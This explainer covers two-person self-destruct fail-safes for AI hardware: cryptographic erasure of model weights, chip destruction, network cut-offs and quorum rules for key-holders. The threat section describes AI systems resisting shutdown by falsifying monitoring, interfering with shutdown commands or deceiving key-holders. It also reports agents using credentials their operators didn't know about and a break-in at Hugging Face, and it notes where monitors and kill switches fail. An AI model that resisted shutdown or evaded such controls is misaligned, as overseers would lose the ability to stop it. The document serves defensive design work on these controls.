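# Two-person self-destruct fail-safes for AI hardware

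## What is a two-person self-destruct fail-safe, and what is it meant to prevent?

A two-person self-destruct fail-safe is a manual device that permanently disables the hardware running an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or the model stored on that hardware. It is designed so that no one person can trigger or block it and the AI system has no access to it. A fail-safe is any device or rule that brings a system to a safe state when something goes wrong. A kill switch is any means of stopping a system at once, whether or not it can be restarted. A self-destruct is a kill switch whose effect on the hardware or the stored model is irreversible. Engineers have fitted devices of this kind to rockets, nuclear weapons and cryptographic equipment for decades. For AI hardware, there are a few recent proposals and a lot of related equipment that stops AI systems without destroying anything.

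### Five parts and one imagined firing

The device has five parts. The key-holders are the people whose approval counts towards firing or disarming it. The trigger is what they operate, such as a pair of key locks or a console that accepts two tokens. A signal path connects the trigger to the actuator. The actuator carries out the command, using something such as a circuit breaker, a cable cutter or a circuit that erases a cryptographic key. The fifth part is whatever the device destroys.

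Suppose a company runs its most capable model in a single locked hall. Monitoring software reports that the model has begun copying its own files to an outside address, and the ordinary command to halt the job has no effect. Two key-holders on shift in different rooms agree by telephone that the alarm is real and turn their keys within ten seconds of each other. When both keys have been turned, the trigger sends current through a dedicated cable, which no computer in the building can switch, to an actuator in a steel box in the hall. The actuator wipes the only key that decrypts the stored model, then opens the breakers that feed the racks. The running copy of the model is lost when the power goes off, and the stored copy remains on the disks but nobody can read it.

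A two-person self-destruct device can fail if one key-holder is asleep or bribed, a lock seizes, a builder drills through the cable, the battery goes flat, or a spare decryption key is stored in another city. The parts work in series, so a fault in any one of them is enough to cause a failure to fire, in which the device does not act when it should. The opposite error is a false firing, in which the device acts when it should not. Much of the difficulty is that preventing one of these errors often makes the other more likely.

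### The hardware in question

A present-day AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, produced by training. Anyone who has the weights and enough suitable computers can run the model. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025), a design for containing dangerous AI systems, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a common storage format, the weights take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one server disk. They can be copied like any other file, leaving the original unchanged.

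Accelerators, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), do most of the arithmetic. Each server holds several of them along with ordinary processors, which distribute incoming requests among the accelerators, move data in and out of their memory and manage the model's access to outside services. A busy service runs several replicas of the same model, so even one data hall contains many copies of the weights. Those in accelerator memory are lost when the power is cut, but those on disk remain.

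The data centre is the building that supplies all this with electricity, cooling and network connections, usually from more than one source each. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, cites two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid. A cut-off therefore has to deal with both supplies, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an emergency shutdown as unplugging the data centre from both primary and backup power. A cut-off also has to cover every network route, because traffic can leave a large site by several routes and a copy can get out through any that is missed.

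The building, the machines and the model may also have different owners. In a scenario described by Colgan and colleagues, a mid-sized firm licenses a model's weights, trains the model further and runs it on leased machines in a data centre that rents space to many customers. The original developer has no operational control over the modified system or the hardware it runs on. A self-destruct device in that setting would have to belong to the landlord or the tenant, and someone would have to have installed it before it was needed.

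The device can also destroy only the hardware it is wired to, so it has to act before a usable copy of the model leaves. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a stolen or escaped copy could run at smaller and more numerous sites than those that could have trained it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls shutdown relatively straightforward for AI systems confined to data centres, but warns that finding copies on consumer hardware or a network of hijacked computers could be effectively impossible.

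### Four actions that share one name

Journalists, vendors and legislators apply the term "kill switch" to at least four different actions, and the differences lie in what survives.

The mildest measure is stopping a job. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes software that halts a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The machines continue with other work, the weights stay where they are, and the company can restart the job. Withdrawing a model from its users has a similar effect. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* recounts that the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its Claude models. Anthropic could not separate American users from the rest, so it disabled access for everyone, leaving the hardware and weights intact.

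Cutting the power or the network stops everything in the affected racks, whatever software they are running. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026) that this is probably "technically trivial" locally and almost impossible globally. A cut-off also stops unrelated computing if other customers share the building. Plugging the cable back in reverses it, which makes it practical to use on mere suspicion but also lets one careless or corrupt technician undo it.

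Erasing the model removes the weights without damaging the equipment. Cryptographic erasure is faster than overwriting every disk. The operator keeps the weights encrypted from the start and destroys the key in an emergency. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting models against the most capable state attackers, calls for accelerators that decrypt data only inside the chip. This is meant to protect a model even when someone has taken over the surrounding server, but such hardware would also suit cryptographic erasure, because fewer readable copies of the weights would exist when the key was destroyed. The erasure is permanent only if no readable copy of the weights and no other copy of the key remains.

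Destroying the equipment is the most expensive of the four, and Mickens and colleagues consider methods as extreme as fire, flooding and electromagnetic pulses. Like erasure, it leaves copies held elsewhere intact, but with the machines gone, nobody can load another copy and run it in the same hall.

Only erasing the model and destroying the equipment fit the definition of self-destruct above. Some cases are borderline, such as a device that cuts a data centre's cables. It destroys the cables, but a repair crew could replace them and run the same model again on the same chips.

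### Who would gain from a firing, and who from silence

Thiergart and colleagues plan for insiders, outsiders who break in over the network, and AI models that work against their operators. They also list supply-chain attacks and physical intrusion. For a destruct device, it matters a great deal which error each attacker would try to cause.

Insiders, meaning people with legitimate access, could want the device to fire wrongly or to fail when it is needed. A technician with a grudge, or one paid by a competitor, would want it to fire because a single false firing would do more damage than he could do by hand. An employee who is secretly stealing the weights would want it not to fire. A tired key-holder could also cause either failure by mistaking a drill for an emergency, or the reverse. Companies also have a financial reason not to fire the device. Hall reports Vermeer's view that companies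 have little incentive to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown carries operational and competitive costs. Destruction costs more than a shutdown, so their reluctance should be greater.

The attackers considered in the draft standard are equivalent to 1,000 skilled people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. If they want the weights, they need the device not to fire until they have copied them. After that, triggering it would benefit them, because it would cripple the victim and perhaps destroy the evidence. Attackers who only want to set a rival back can trigger the device without stealing anything. This is a serious objection to kill switches in general, and The Indian Express (2026) describes earlier worries that hackers could take over the ones in smartphones and web infrastructure. The objection is stronger for a self-destruct device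 because the owner cannot simply switch everything back on.

The threat specific to this subject is the AI system itself, and the main danger is that it will stop a shutdown order from being given or carried out. If a system's behaviour aims at finishing a task, avoiding shutdown serves that aim, whether or not the system wants anything in the human sense. Colgan and colleagues describe how a system might falsify monitoring data so that nobody concludes anything is wrong, interfere with the computers that would carry the shutdown order, or persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would give it. They already see signs of the early stages in agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks) that have acquired and used credentials their operators didn't know about.

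In The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026), veteran security researcher Gary McGraw blames a very badly engineered test environment for one of the best known of those incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the software company Hugging Face. He also objects to describing models as if they escape or lie. He may well be right about the cause, but this changes little for the designer of a fail-safe, because a badly engineered enclosure that lets a model reach the trigger is a problem whether or not the model is said to have escaped.

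False firing is possible here too, though it gets less attention. The draft standard lists sabotage of research among the risks from misaligned models, and false readings can indicate an emergency that doesn't exist as well as hide a real one. The key-holders depend on imperfect instruments and can't respond to an attack that the instruments miss. Anthropic tested its own monitoring, as it stood with a model released in February 2026, against 40 simulated attacks, each tried ten times. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, half of the attacks escaped detection in all ten tries, and the monitoring caught only eight every time.

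### Two people to do what?

"Two-person" could mean that two people are needed to fire the device, to disarm it, or both. Disarming here means either taking the device out of readiness for maintenance or cancelling a firing already under way.

In the simplest arrangement, a site manager and a security officer are the only key-holders. If firing the device takes both of them, neither can destroy the hardware alone in anger or by mistake, but either can block a firing by refusing, being on an aeroplane, or believing a false story from the AI system. If instead either can fire the device alone and disarming it takes both, an adversary has to neutralise both people to block a firing, but needs only one of them to get the hardware destroyed.

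With exactly two key-holders, no rule can satisfy both requirements. If both must agree so that neither can fire the device alone, either one can block it by refusing. The solution is a larger group with a quorum, where any k of n key-holders can fire the device. Two out of three is enough. Mickens and colleagues propose seven administrators, of whom three can tighten the restrictions on a model and five must agree to relax them. "Two-person" is therefore slightly misleading and is best read as a minimum: it should take at least two people to fire the device and at least two to prevent it from being fired.

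"Two-person" can also refer to either of two rules. Dual authorisation requires two people to approve an action, while two-person integrity requires that nobody is ever alone with the protected equipment. Thiergart and colleagues call for dual authorisation for critical operations on the most sensitive models, and two-person integrity in the areas that house them. A destruct device needs both, because requiring two people to trigger it does little good if one person alone can tamper with the actuator.

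### How far the idea has got

No AI developer appears to have publicly described a self-destruct device for its hardware, two-person or otherwise. Axios reports that there is no red button. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, told Hall that the AI kill switch is "more of an aspiration than a reality", though he was speaking of kill switches in general, most of which would not destroy anything. Companies may have undisclosed arrangements. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that most AI laboratories have different ways of pulling the plug, but outsiders cannot check what those are.

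Existing systems stop AI work without destroying the hardware. OpenAI uses Control Room across its research computers, and *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) adds that the company's public service already had separate ways to take a model down. The 35 seconds in the title start only after the decision to stop. When a monitor raises a flag, OpenAI gives its teams 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot. MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, has a product called Agent Kill Switch that blocks the credentials an agent needs. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* describes Nvidia's Sentry, launched in September 2026, as hardware-level protection that monitors agents and quarantines those that stray. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down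 their systems, but not to destroy them.

Other schemes, which are still proposals, would be built into the chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think-tank in Washington, suggested in 2024 that chips should not run without a valid operating licence, a signed permission that expires. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of independent "security blocks" through each accelerator, so that an attacker with physical access could not defeat the mechanism at a single point. Both schemes are meant to stop unauthorised people from using a chip, and neither depends on destroying it.

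Guillotine therefore comes closest to a published design for the device described here. It has human administrators who vote, a control console on wiring that the model's processors cannot reach, and a final setting that destroys the installation. However, it was presented in a 2025 operating systems workshop paper and would need processors that nobody makes. Mickens and colleagues concede that their discussion is speculative, since the systems they fear did not exist when they wrote. They specify the voting rule, including the number of administrators, but only list physical means for the actuator without engineering any of them, so a designer has to look outside AI for that part.

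## What has to be destroyed, and how quickly can it be done?

The last of Guillotine's six isolation levels is the destructive one, and an operator can use the first five without ruining anything expensive. Mickens and colleagues tie each level to a specific change in the model's surroundings, so it is fairly easy to see what the operator gives up at each step.

### From extra logging to a burnt hall

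At the standard level, the model can receive any input and send any output that Guillotine's ordinary restrictions allow. The probation level narrows those inputs and outputs, or adds logging, on instructions from the control console. The severed level removes all the model's ports, the channels through which it reaches networks, disks and accelerators. The model's processors stay on so that separate supervising processors can read its memory, alter it, or feed it simulated inputs and observe the result.

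Offline powers down both sets of processors and physically disconnects the network and power cables, which staff can reverse. Decapitation also damages the cables, so someone has to replace them by hand before the model can run again. Immolation destroys the processors, cables, cooling and the rest of the installation.

These measures become gradually harder to reverse, but only immolation is irreversible in the sense that a self-destruct requires. Going offline permanently erases working memory, including any trace of what the model was computing when the power went off. An operator with a duty to preserve evidence may want to copy that memory first. Decapitation mostly adds delay, since the weights and the chips survive. A technician whom the model has talked into helping could push a plug back in within seconds, whereas replacing a cut power feed takes parts and tools, and probably the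 help of colleagues who will ask questions.

Guillotine only partly separates shutdown that staff can undo from destruction. When its supervising software fails an internal check, it reboots into the offline level, which staff can reverse. But Mickens and colleagues set the same approval threshold for every move to a stricter level, so the three administrators who can order extra logging can also order immolation.

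None of the six levels erases the model while leaving the machines intact. To permanently erase the weights, an operator has to go directly from cutting cables to wrecking the building, although a much quicker and cheaper method exists.

### Thirty-two bytes instead of two terabytes

A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes. The obvious way to erase it is to overwrite it, and a drive that writes 5 gigabytes per second needs 400 seconds to do that once. Splitting the file across eight drives cuts the time to 50 seconds, but every other copy must be overwritten too.

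The standard American advice on erasing storage is Special Publication 800-88, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the July draft of its second revision, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) advise against the old practice of overwriting hard drives as many as 39 times, because it adds very little protection. Overwriting the model above 39 times would take four hours and twenty minutes.

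Overwriting can also miss part of the drive. Flash memory, which most fast server drives use, keeps spare cells and moves data around to spread wear. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical capacity, of which the user can address only 900. The other 124 gigabytes may hold old data that ordinary write commands never reach. Some drives have a dedicated erase command that covers the spare cells, but the owner has to trust that the manufacturer implemented it properly.

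Cryptographic erasure avoids both problems because only the encryption key has to be erased. A 256-bit key occupies 32 bytes, and the model it protects is 62.5 billion times larger. Chandramouli and Hibbard say this kind of erasure usually takes a fraction of a second. That time doesn't depend on the size of the model, because the key stays the same size.

The key belongs in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores cryptographic keys and can demand a quorum before it uses them. For AI weights, a workable procedure would have five steps:

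1. Before any weights reach a disk, the operator generates a data key and sets the storage to encrypt everything with it.
2. The HSM encrypts the data key with a second key, called a wrapping key, which never leaves the HSM. Only the encrypted form of the data key goes onto the disk.
3. To start the model, the servers send the encrypted data key to the HSM, which decrypts it and returns it. The servers then decrypt the weights into accelerator memory.
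4. To fire the device, the trigger makes the HSM erase the wrapping key. The encrypted data key is now useless, and so are the encrypted weights.
5. Breakers cut the power to the racks, which clears the weights and the data key from working memory.

Anyone who seizes the disks after the key is destroyed has 2 terabytes of apparently random data. Recovering the model from it means guessing the key or breaking the cipher. A 256-bit key has roughly 10<sup>77</sup> possible values, far too many to guess, so a sensible attacker would look for a spare copy of the key or the weights.

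### Spare keys and stray weights

Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against relying on cryptographic erasure if the owner turned on encryption after sensitive data had already been stored on the drive, or if nobody knows whether that happened. An AI company therefore can't rely on encrypting an existing model in place. The most likely leftovers are things like a copy on a researcher's workstation, a version saved partway through training, or a compressed variant that engineers made to cut running costs, and any of these might be fully usable.

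A spare key also undermines the method. The draft guidance warns organisations not to trust it on devices whose keys have been backed up or escrowed (copied and lodged with someone else for safekeeping), unless they know very well how and where the copies are kept. But companies have a good reason to keep spares. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a workshop report on controls built into AI chips, estimates that each leading developer spends hundreds of millions of dollars or more on its AI work. Without a spare key, a developer could lose the product of that spending if its only HSM broke down.

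One compromise is to keep the spare key in a second HSM, wired to the same trigger. This protects the company if one module fails, but the self-destruct now succeeds only if both modules erase their keys. If each does so 99 times out of 100, independently of the other, the pair succeeds about 98 times out of 100. With five modules, the figure falls to about 95.

NIST replaced the draft with the final *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* in September 2025. Its announcement says the final version clarifies when externally managed keys are potentially acceptable. This applies here because an HSM that guards the weights on a rack of drives is an external key manager. The announcement also refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, for erasing the keys themselves.

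Engineers call that last operation zeroization. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (FIPS 140-3, 2019) applies the international standard ISO/IEC 19790 to cryptographic equipment used by the US government, with four levels of increasing security. The security company atsec summarised the rules in *High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements Introduced with FIPS 140-3 (ISO/IEC 19790)* (2020). Every module must offer zeroization. At level 1 it may be procedural, which can mean a person following written steps. From level 2 upwards, the module must indicate when zeroization is complete. At level 4, zeroization must cover both protected and unprotected parameters and return the module to its factory state.

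A destruct device should not rely on the level 1 rule, since a person working through a checklist is slow and might be the insider the device is meant to guard against. Without the completion signal from level 2, the key-holders would not know whether they had destroyed the model or needed to fall back on a cruder method. These rules apply only within the module, so once the HSM has released a data key to a server, the server has to erase that copy.

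Destroying the key does not stop a model that is already running, because its decrypted weights are in accelerator memory. The model will keep answering requests until it loses power. In the meantime, anyone who controls the server could save the weights to an unencrypted disk, making the key's destruction useless. Cutting the power is therefore essential, and the HSM needs its own power source, or the breakers could shut it down before it erases the key.

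Cryptographic erasure also lets an operator destroy one customer's model without erasing other customers' data, because a drive can encrypt different portions of its contents with different keys. This matters for companies that rent their machines. Chandramouli and Hibbard consider partial erasure riskier than clearing the whole drive, since data may have spilled outside its assigned area. But they accept that destroying the key may be the only viable option for cloud storage, where the customer has no access to the physical disks.

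### Where the seconds go

The speed of erasure affects how much of the model an intruder can copy before it finishes. An intruder copying the 2-terabyte model out of the building at 10 gigabits (1.25 gigabytes) per second would need 1,600 seconds, or just under 27 minutes, to take all of it. Up to 500 gigabytes, a quarter of the model, could leave during a 400-second overwrite, compared with about 0.6 gigabytes during a half-second erasure.

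The time people take to decide is a bigger problem than either, and a faster actuator can't make up for it. At 10 gigabits per second, a thief would have copied the whole model within the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows its teams to check an alarm.

The right response also depends on what the intruder is copying. If he has taken encrypted files but not the key, destroying the key makes his copy worthless too, even if he took the files an hour earlier. If he is reading decrypted weights from a server's memory, erasing the key won't slow him down, and only cutting the network will.

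It therefore makes sense to cut the network connection first, on mere suspicion, because staff can restore it if the alarm is false. Guillotine's severed level does this while leaving the model's memory available for inspection. The key-holders can then take a few minutes to decide whether to go ahead with the irreversible step, since waiting is much less risky once the connection is cut. This only works if the cut-off closes every route, because a model or an insider with a way around it would benefit from the delay.

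### Ruining the chips

The main argument for destroying the hardware as well as the model is that erasing the model alone leaves a hall full of accelerators that could run another copy. O'Gara and colleagues point out that hardware, unlike data and algorithms, is a physical resource that its owner can withhold. They also note that a handful of companies dominate the supply of advanced chips, so an attacker who loses them can't easily buy replacements.

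The most direct way to disable a chip permanently is to damage the die, the piece of silicon that carries its circuits. A second method is to delete its boot keys, secret values stored on the chip that many processors use to check or decrypt their start-up software. A chip that depends on these keys can't start without them, but its silicon is undamaged, so a manufacturer able to load new keys could restore it unless the design prevents that. In a third method, a control circuit wears out chosen parts of the chip on command by driving them harder than they can tolerate for long. This ageing would normally take years.

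Deleting a boot key should take about as long as deleting any other key, because the operation is much the same. There is little evidence on how long the other two would take. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* grades hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are controls built into AI chips, as low in technological readiness, meaning that they lack even functional prototypes. It gives data-centre-level controls its highest grade, meaning that they face no technological hurdles. Any firing time for a self-destroying accelerator is therefore a guess, whereas a company can buy breakers and HSMs and time them itself.

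*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more hopeful. It describes a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip and control, for example, which other chips the AI chip can communicate with. An enclosure around both could destroy the AI chip if it detected tampering. The report estimates that one version of the processor could be designed and tested in less than two years and then fitted onto existing chips. But that estimate dates from November 2024, assumes that someone funds the work, and covers the whole control system, of which the destructive enclosure is one possible part. O'Gara and colleagues, writing a little later, still list cost, lead time and robust protection against tampering among the open questions.

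Even a highly reliable destruct circuit would leave some chips working in a large cluster, a problem that a laboratory prototype would not reveal. Leading developers typically train on very large numbers of chips, and O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators as an example. If a destruct circuit works in 99.9 per cent of 100,000 chips, 100 of them survive. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 can hold the 2-terabyte model from the earlier example. If somebody gathered the survivors into the same racks, they could hold four copies of its weights, though they would run fewer because the model also needs working memory. Crippling a training programme would therefore require a much less reliable destruct circuit than stopping every copy of the model from running.

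Wrecking equipment does not guarantee that its data is unreadable. Chandramouli and Hibbard count a drive as destroyed only when state-of-the-art laboratory techniques can't recover its contents. Bending a drive, cutting it or shooting a hole through it may leave parts of it readable. Strong magnetic fields, long used to erase hard disks, are not enough to erase flash memory, and they can disable a device without removing its data. The flooding and electromagnetic pulses that Guillotine allows for might likewise destroy the servers but leave readable weights in the drives' memory chips. Erasing the encryption key first largely solves this problem, because any data a laboratory recovers is still encrypted.

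### The options side by side

The speeds below for overwriting and key erasure follow from the figures above. The other speeds, and all the entries for danger and cost, are rough judgements based on how each method works, because measurements on AI hardware are lacking.

| Action | Speed once ordered | Reversible? | What survives | Danger to staff | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sever all ports | Seconds or less | Yes | Weights, chips and working memory | None | Interrupted service |
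| Disconnect power and network | Seconds | Yes, except for working memory | Weights on disk, chips | Low | Downtime and unsaved work |
| Damage the cables | Seconds | After repairs | Weights on disk, chips | Low to moderate | Downtime and new cables |
| Overwrite 2 TB on one drive | 400 seconds | No | Chips, and perhaps data in spare cells | None | The model, if there is no other copy |
| Erase the key and cut the power | Fraction of a second for the key, seconds for the power | No, if no spare key exists | Chips and encrypted files | Low | The model, if there is no other copy |
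| Delete the chips' boot keys | Probably under a second | Only if the maker can reload them | Weights on disk, silicon | Low | Most or all of the accelerators |
| Damage or wear out the chips | Unknown | No | Weights on disk | Depends on the method | The accelerators |
| Destroy the hall | Unknown, plus evacuation | No | Perhaps data in damaged drives | High | Up to billions of dollars |

On these figures, erasing the key and cutting the power is the best default. It is fast and permanent, hurts nobody, and leaves the data centre usable. But it depends on somebody having tracked every key and every readable copy for years beforehand, and the people who trigger the device cannot check this when they use it.

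Destroying the hall, by contrast, works even on machines whose records are a mess. But anyone inside has to leave first, which adds minutes to a method that might otherwise be quick. A safety interlock that prevents firing while the hall is occupied would also let any insider block the device simply by staying in the room. The cost is hard to justify as well, since O'Gara and colleagues expect the largest data centres under construction to cost billions of dollars. Destroying the hall makes most sense as a last resort, when the operators no longer trust their own key management or have good evidence that the machines are compromised.

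### Copies in other places

If a company serves a model from five similar data centres and destroys one, it loses a fifth of its capacity, but the other four still have copies of the model. It would have to destroy all five to eliminate the model, and do so almost simultaneously if there is any chance that the model or an intruder could react to the first destruction by moving a copy somewhere safer.

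Erasing the last copy of a key makes every backup encrypted with it unreadable, even one in another city, whereas physical methods have to reach the disks themselves. But every site serving the model needs the key too. The company could keep one HSM and have the other sites request the key from it over a network. That leaves only one device to destroy, but a single broken link could stop a site from restarting its model. Alternatively, the company could install an HSM at each site, each with its own trigger. Either way, copies of the model already running at other sites keep running until someone cuts their power.

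Local destruction is most useful when the weights have never left the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a promising approach that uses strong security to keep weights inside a data centre and monitors the centre closely. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* grades the security of model weights as medium in readiness, meaning that it would take significant effort in practice. The paper also lists the idea of models that can run only on specific hardware. Destroying that hardware would make every copy of such a model unusable, including stolen ones. Unfortunately, the paper gives its lowest readiness grade to both this idea and the self-destroying chips it would have to rely on.

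If a developer publishes a model's weights, as Meta did with Llama 3.1, the keys and breakers in its own buildings have no effect on the copies other people have downloaded. If a copy escapes or is stolen, someone has to find the machine running it before anyone can switch it off. *Technical Requirements* suggests tracing a rogue system through its internet address, or through watermarks and detectors of AI-written text. Strict identity checks by cloud providers and online financial services could slow the system's spread by making it harder to rent computers or collect money.

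For a system that has spread across personal computers, the paper offers only topics for further research: shutting down parts of the electrical grid, disabling electronics over a wide area, or using cyber weapons that reach very large numbers of machines. It leaves open whether any of these is feasible. A grid shutdown would harm hospitals and households long before it stopped the last copy, and it would not affect copies on disks that were already unplugged.

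## How many people should it take to fire it, and how many to block it?

Under a plain two-key rule, either key-holder can block a firing, and a third compulsory key would give a third person the same power.

In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) ran an online election in which three trustees each held part of the key needed to read the result, and all three parts were needed. Bruce Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, reports that one trustee irretrievably lost his part, so nobody could read the result and the association had to hold the election again.

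The IACR had required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude. According to heise online's *WTF*, the cryptographers apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. For the second vote, they required only two of the three trustees. This tolerates a lost key but also lets two trustees collude.

### Why three key-holders is the minimum

Suppose any k of n key-holders can fire the device. If b of them refuse or are away, the remaining n − b can't fire it if n − b is less than k. The smallest group that can block a firing therefore has n − k + 1 members.

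In a group of n people, the number needed to fire the device and the number needed to block it add up to n + 1. Requiring one more person to fire it therefore means one fewer is needed to block it. If both numbers must be at least two, they add up to at least four, so n must be at least three. That makes 2-of-3 the smallest design in which it takes two people to fire the device and two to block it.

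A 2-of-3 rule withstands one bad key-holder, whether that person wants to fire the self-destruct wrongly or block it when it should fire. Withstanding two takes a 3-of-5 rule, which a reader of Schneier's blog suggested for the IACR. In general, withstanding t bad key-holders takes at least 2t + 1 people.

In *How to Share a Secret*, Adi Shamir (1979) recommended the same pattern, n = 2k − 1, for protecting cryptographic keys. He was weighing the risk of theft against the risk of loss, which are similar to the risks of false firing and failure to fire. He also warned that if everyone in a group has a veto, any member can paralyse it. He suggested choosing k and n so that a large enough majority can act and a large enough minority can block the action.

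### The odds for each rule

Suppose each key-holder has a 0.1 chance of being unavailable or refusing to act in an emergency, and a 0.01 chance of turning the key when he shouldn't. Suppose also that the key-holders are independent of one another. These numbers are illustrative.

A single key-holder then fails to fire the device with probability 0.10. Under a 2-of-2 rule both must be available, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the failure rate is 0.19. Adding the second person has almost doubled it. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the device fails if exactly two people are unavailable, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

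3 × 0.1<sup>2</sup> × 0.9 + 0.1<sup>3</sup> = 0.028

A 3-of-7 rule fails only if at least five of the seven are unavailable:

21 × 0.1<sup>5</sup> × 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 7 × 0.1<sup>6</sup> × 0.9 + 0.1<sup>7</sup> ≈ 0.0002

A false firing requires at least k people to act wrongly on the same occasion. The chance is 0.01 for one person and 0.01<sup>2</sup> = 0.0001 for 2-of-2. For 2-of-3 it is 3 × 0.01<sup>2</sup> × 0.99 + 0.01<sup>3</sup>, or about 0.0003, because three different pairs could make the mistake. Seven people can form 35 different trios, so for 3-of-7 it is close to 35 × 0.01<sup>3</sup>, or about 0.00003.

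| Rule | People needed to fire | People needed to block | Failure to fire | False firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1-of-2 | 1 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 2-of-2 | 2 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.0001 |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 0.028 | 0.0003 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 0.009 | 0.00001 |
| 3-of-7 | 3 | 5 | 0.0002 | 0.00003 |
| 4-of-7 | 4 | 4 | 0.003 | 0.0000003 |
| 5-of-7 | 5 | 3 | 0.026 | 0.000000002 |

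Going from 2-of-2 to 2-of-3 triples the chance of a false firing but cuts the chance of a failure to fire almost sevenfold. Both chances are lower with 2-of-3 than with a single key-holder.

A 0.1 chance that a key-holder is unavailable is optimistic if they have only minutes to respond, since someone asleep at home is effectively unavailable. If the chance is 0.3, a 2-of-3 rule fails 22 per cent of the time and a 3-of-7 rule about 3 per cent. Three key-holders are therefore enough only if the company keeps them on call, and a company that won't pay for that needs a bigger group.

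Bigger groups also have drawbacks. Every extra key-holder is another person to vet and another token to lose, and for a fixed k, the number of combinations that could fire the device by mistake grows quickly. Thales' *MofN Secret Sharing (quorum or multi-person access control)*, a manual for a line of hardware security modules, allows up to 16 shares but generally recommends fewer. It advises customers to decide how many officers must always be available, then add enough others to cover holidays, sickness and business travel. It also warns that a larger quorum takes longer to authenticate and may run into the equipment's time limits, which matters more for an emergency device than for most other uses of these modules.

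### When everyone is away at once

Independence means that one key-holder's absence doesn't change the probability that the others are absent. The assumption fails if they share a flight, a telephone network or a manager, or if they all believe the same false story.

The internet's address system uses a quorum to control the single master key that protects its top level, the root zone. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers to activate any hardware security module holding the key. The officers must come from separate organisations with no affiliation to the bodies that run the root zone. On the assumptions above, a three-of-seven quorum would fail about twice in 10,000 attempts.

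In March 2020, however, *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* (Davies, 2020) reported that IANA did not have high confidence of reaching its normal quorums. Airlines had grounded flights because of the pandemic, governments and employers had restricted travel, and some participants had withdrawn for personal reasons. *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (Digital Watch, 2020) reports that four outside representatives sent their safe-deposit keys to staff, who stood in for them while they watched online. This meant the ceremony could go ahead, but for its duration the staff held the keys of the outsiders who were there to check their organisation.

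The organisers had weeks to arrange this, while the key-holders of a destruct device might have ten minutes. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that each ceremony produces three months' worth of signatures, so the organisers knew well in advance when they would need the next batch.

Even a rare event that keeps every key-holder away removes most of the benefit of a large group. If the chance of such an event is 1 per cent, the failure rate for 3-of-7 rises from 0.0002 to about 0.010, and for 2-of-3 from 0.028 to about 0.038. The 2-of-3 group then fails less than four times as often as the 3-of-7 group, instead of about 160 times as often. Beyond a certain point, spreading key-holders across different buildings, and different employers if possible, makes more sense than appointing more of them.

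### Three votes for a pause, three for a fire

Guillotine requires three of seven administrators' votes to tighten its restrictions and five to relax them, so it takes five administrators to block a tightening and three to block a relaxation. An AI system that manipulates its administrators to gain more freedom has to win over five of them, whether to relax the restrictions or to block a tightening. Mickens and colleagues intend the rule to favor safety and to withstand a model that has corrupted some of the administrators.

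The rule is well designed against that threat. It protects less well against an insider who wants to ruin the company. Destroying the site takes no more votes than a pause, so he needs only two accomplices. Mickens and colleagues treat destruction as the strictest setting on a single scale, which makes sense if the model is the only danger but makes less sense if an insider may want the site destroyed.

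The scheme's supervising software can also move the system to a stricter level by itself, though never to a looser one, and there is no limit on how strict a level it can choose. A designer using the scheme should not let the software go past the offline level, because a false reading could then burn down the hall without a vote.

Requiring more people to approve actions that are harder to undo would address the sabotage problem. Staff can correct a mistaken pause within the hour, so it is reasonable to let two or three people order one. Destroying the hardware by mistake may cost billions of dollars, and the delay from gathering more votes should do little harm if the network is already cut.

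A higher threshold for destruction makes the device least dependable at its most drastic setting, which the operators would use only after the milder ones had failed. By then, some key-holders may be unreachable or under the influence of whoever is causing the emergency. Raising the destruction threshold from three of seven key-holders to five would increase the chance that the device fails to fire from about 0.0002 to 0.026. It would also let three people block a firing, instead of five.

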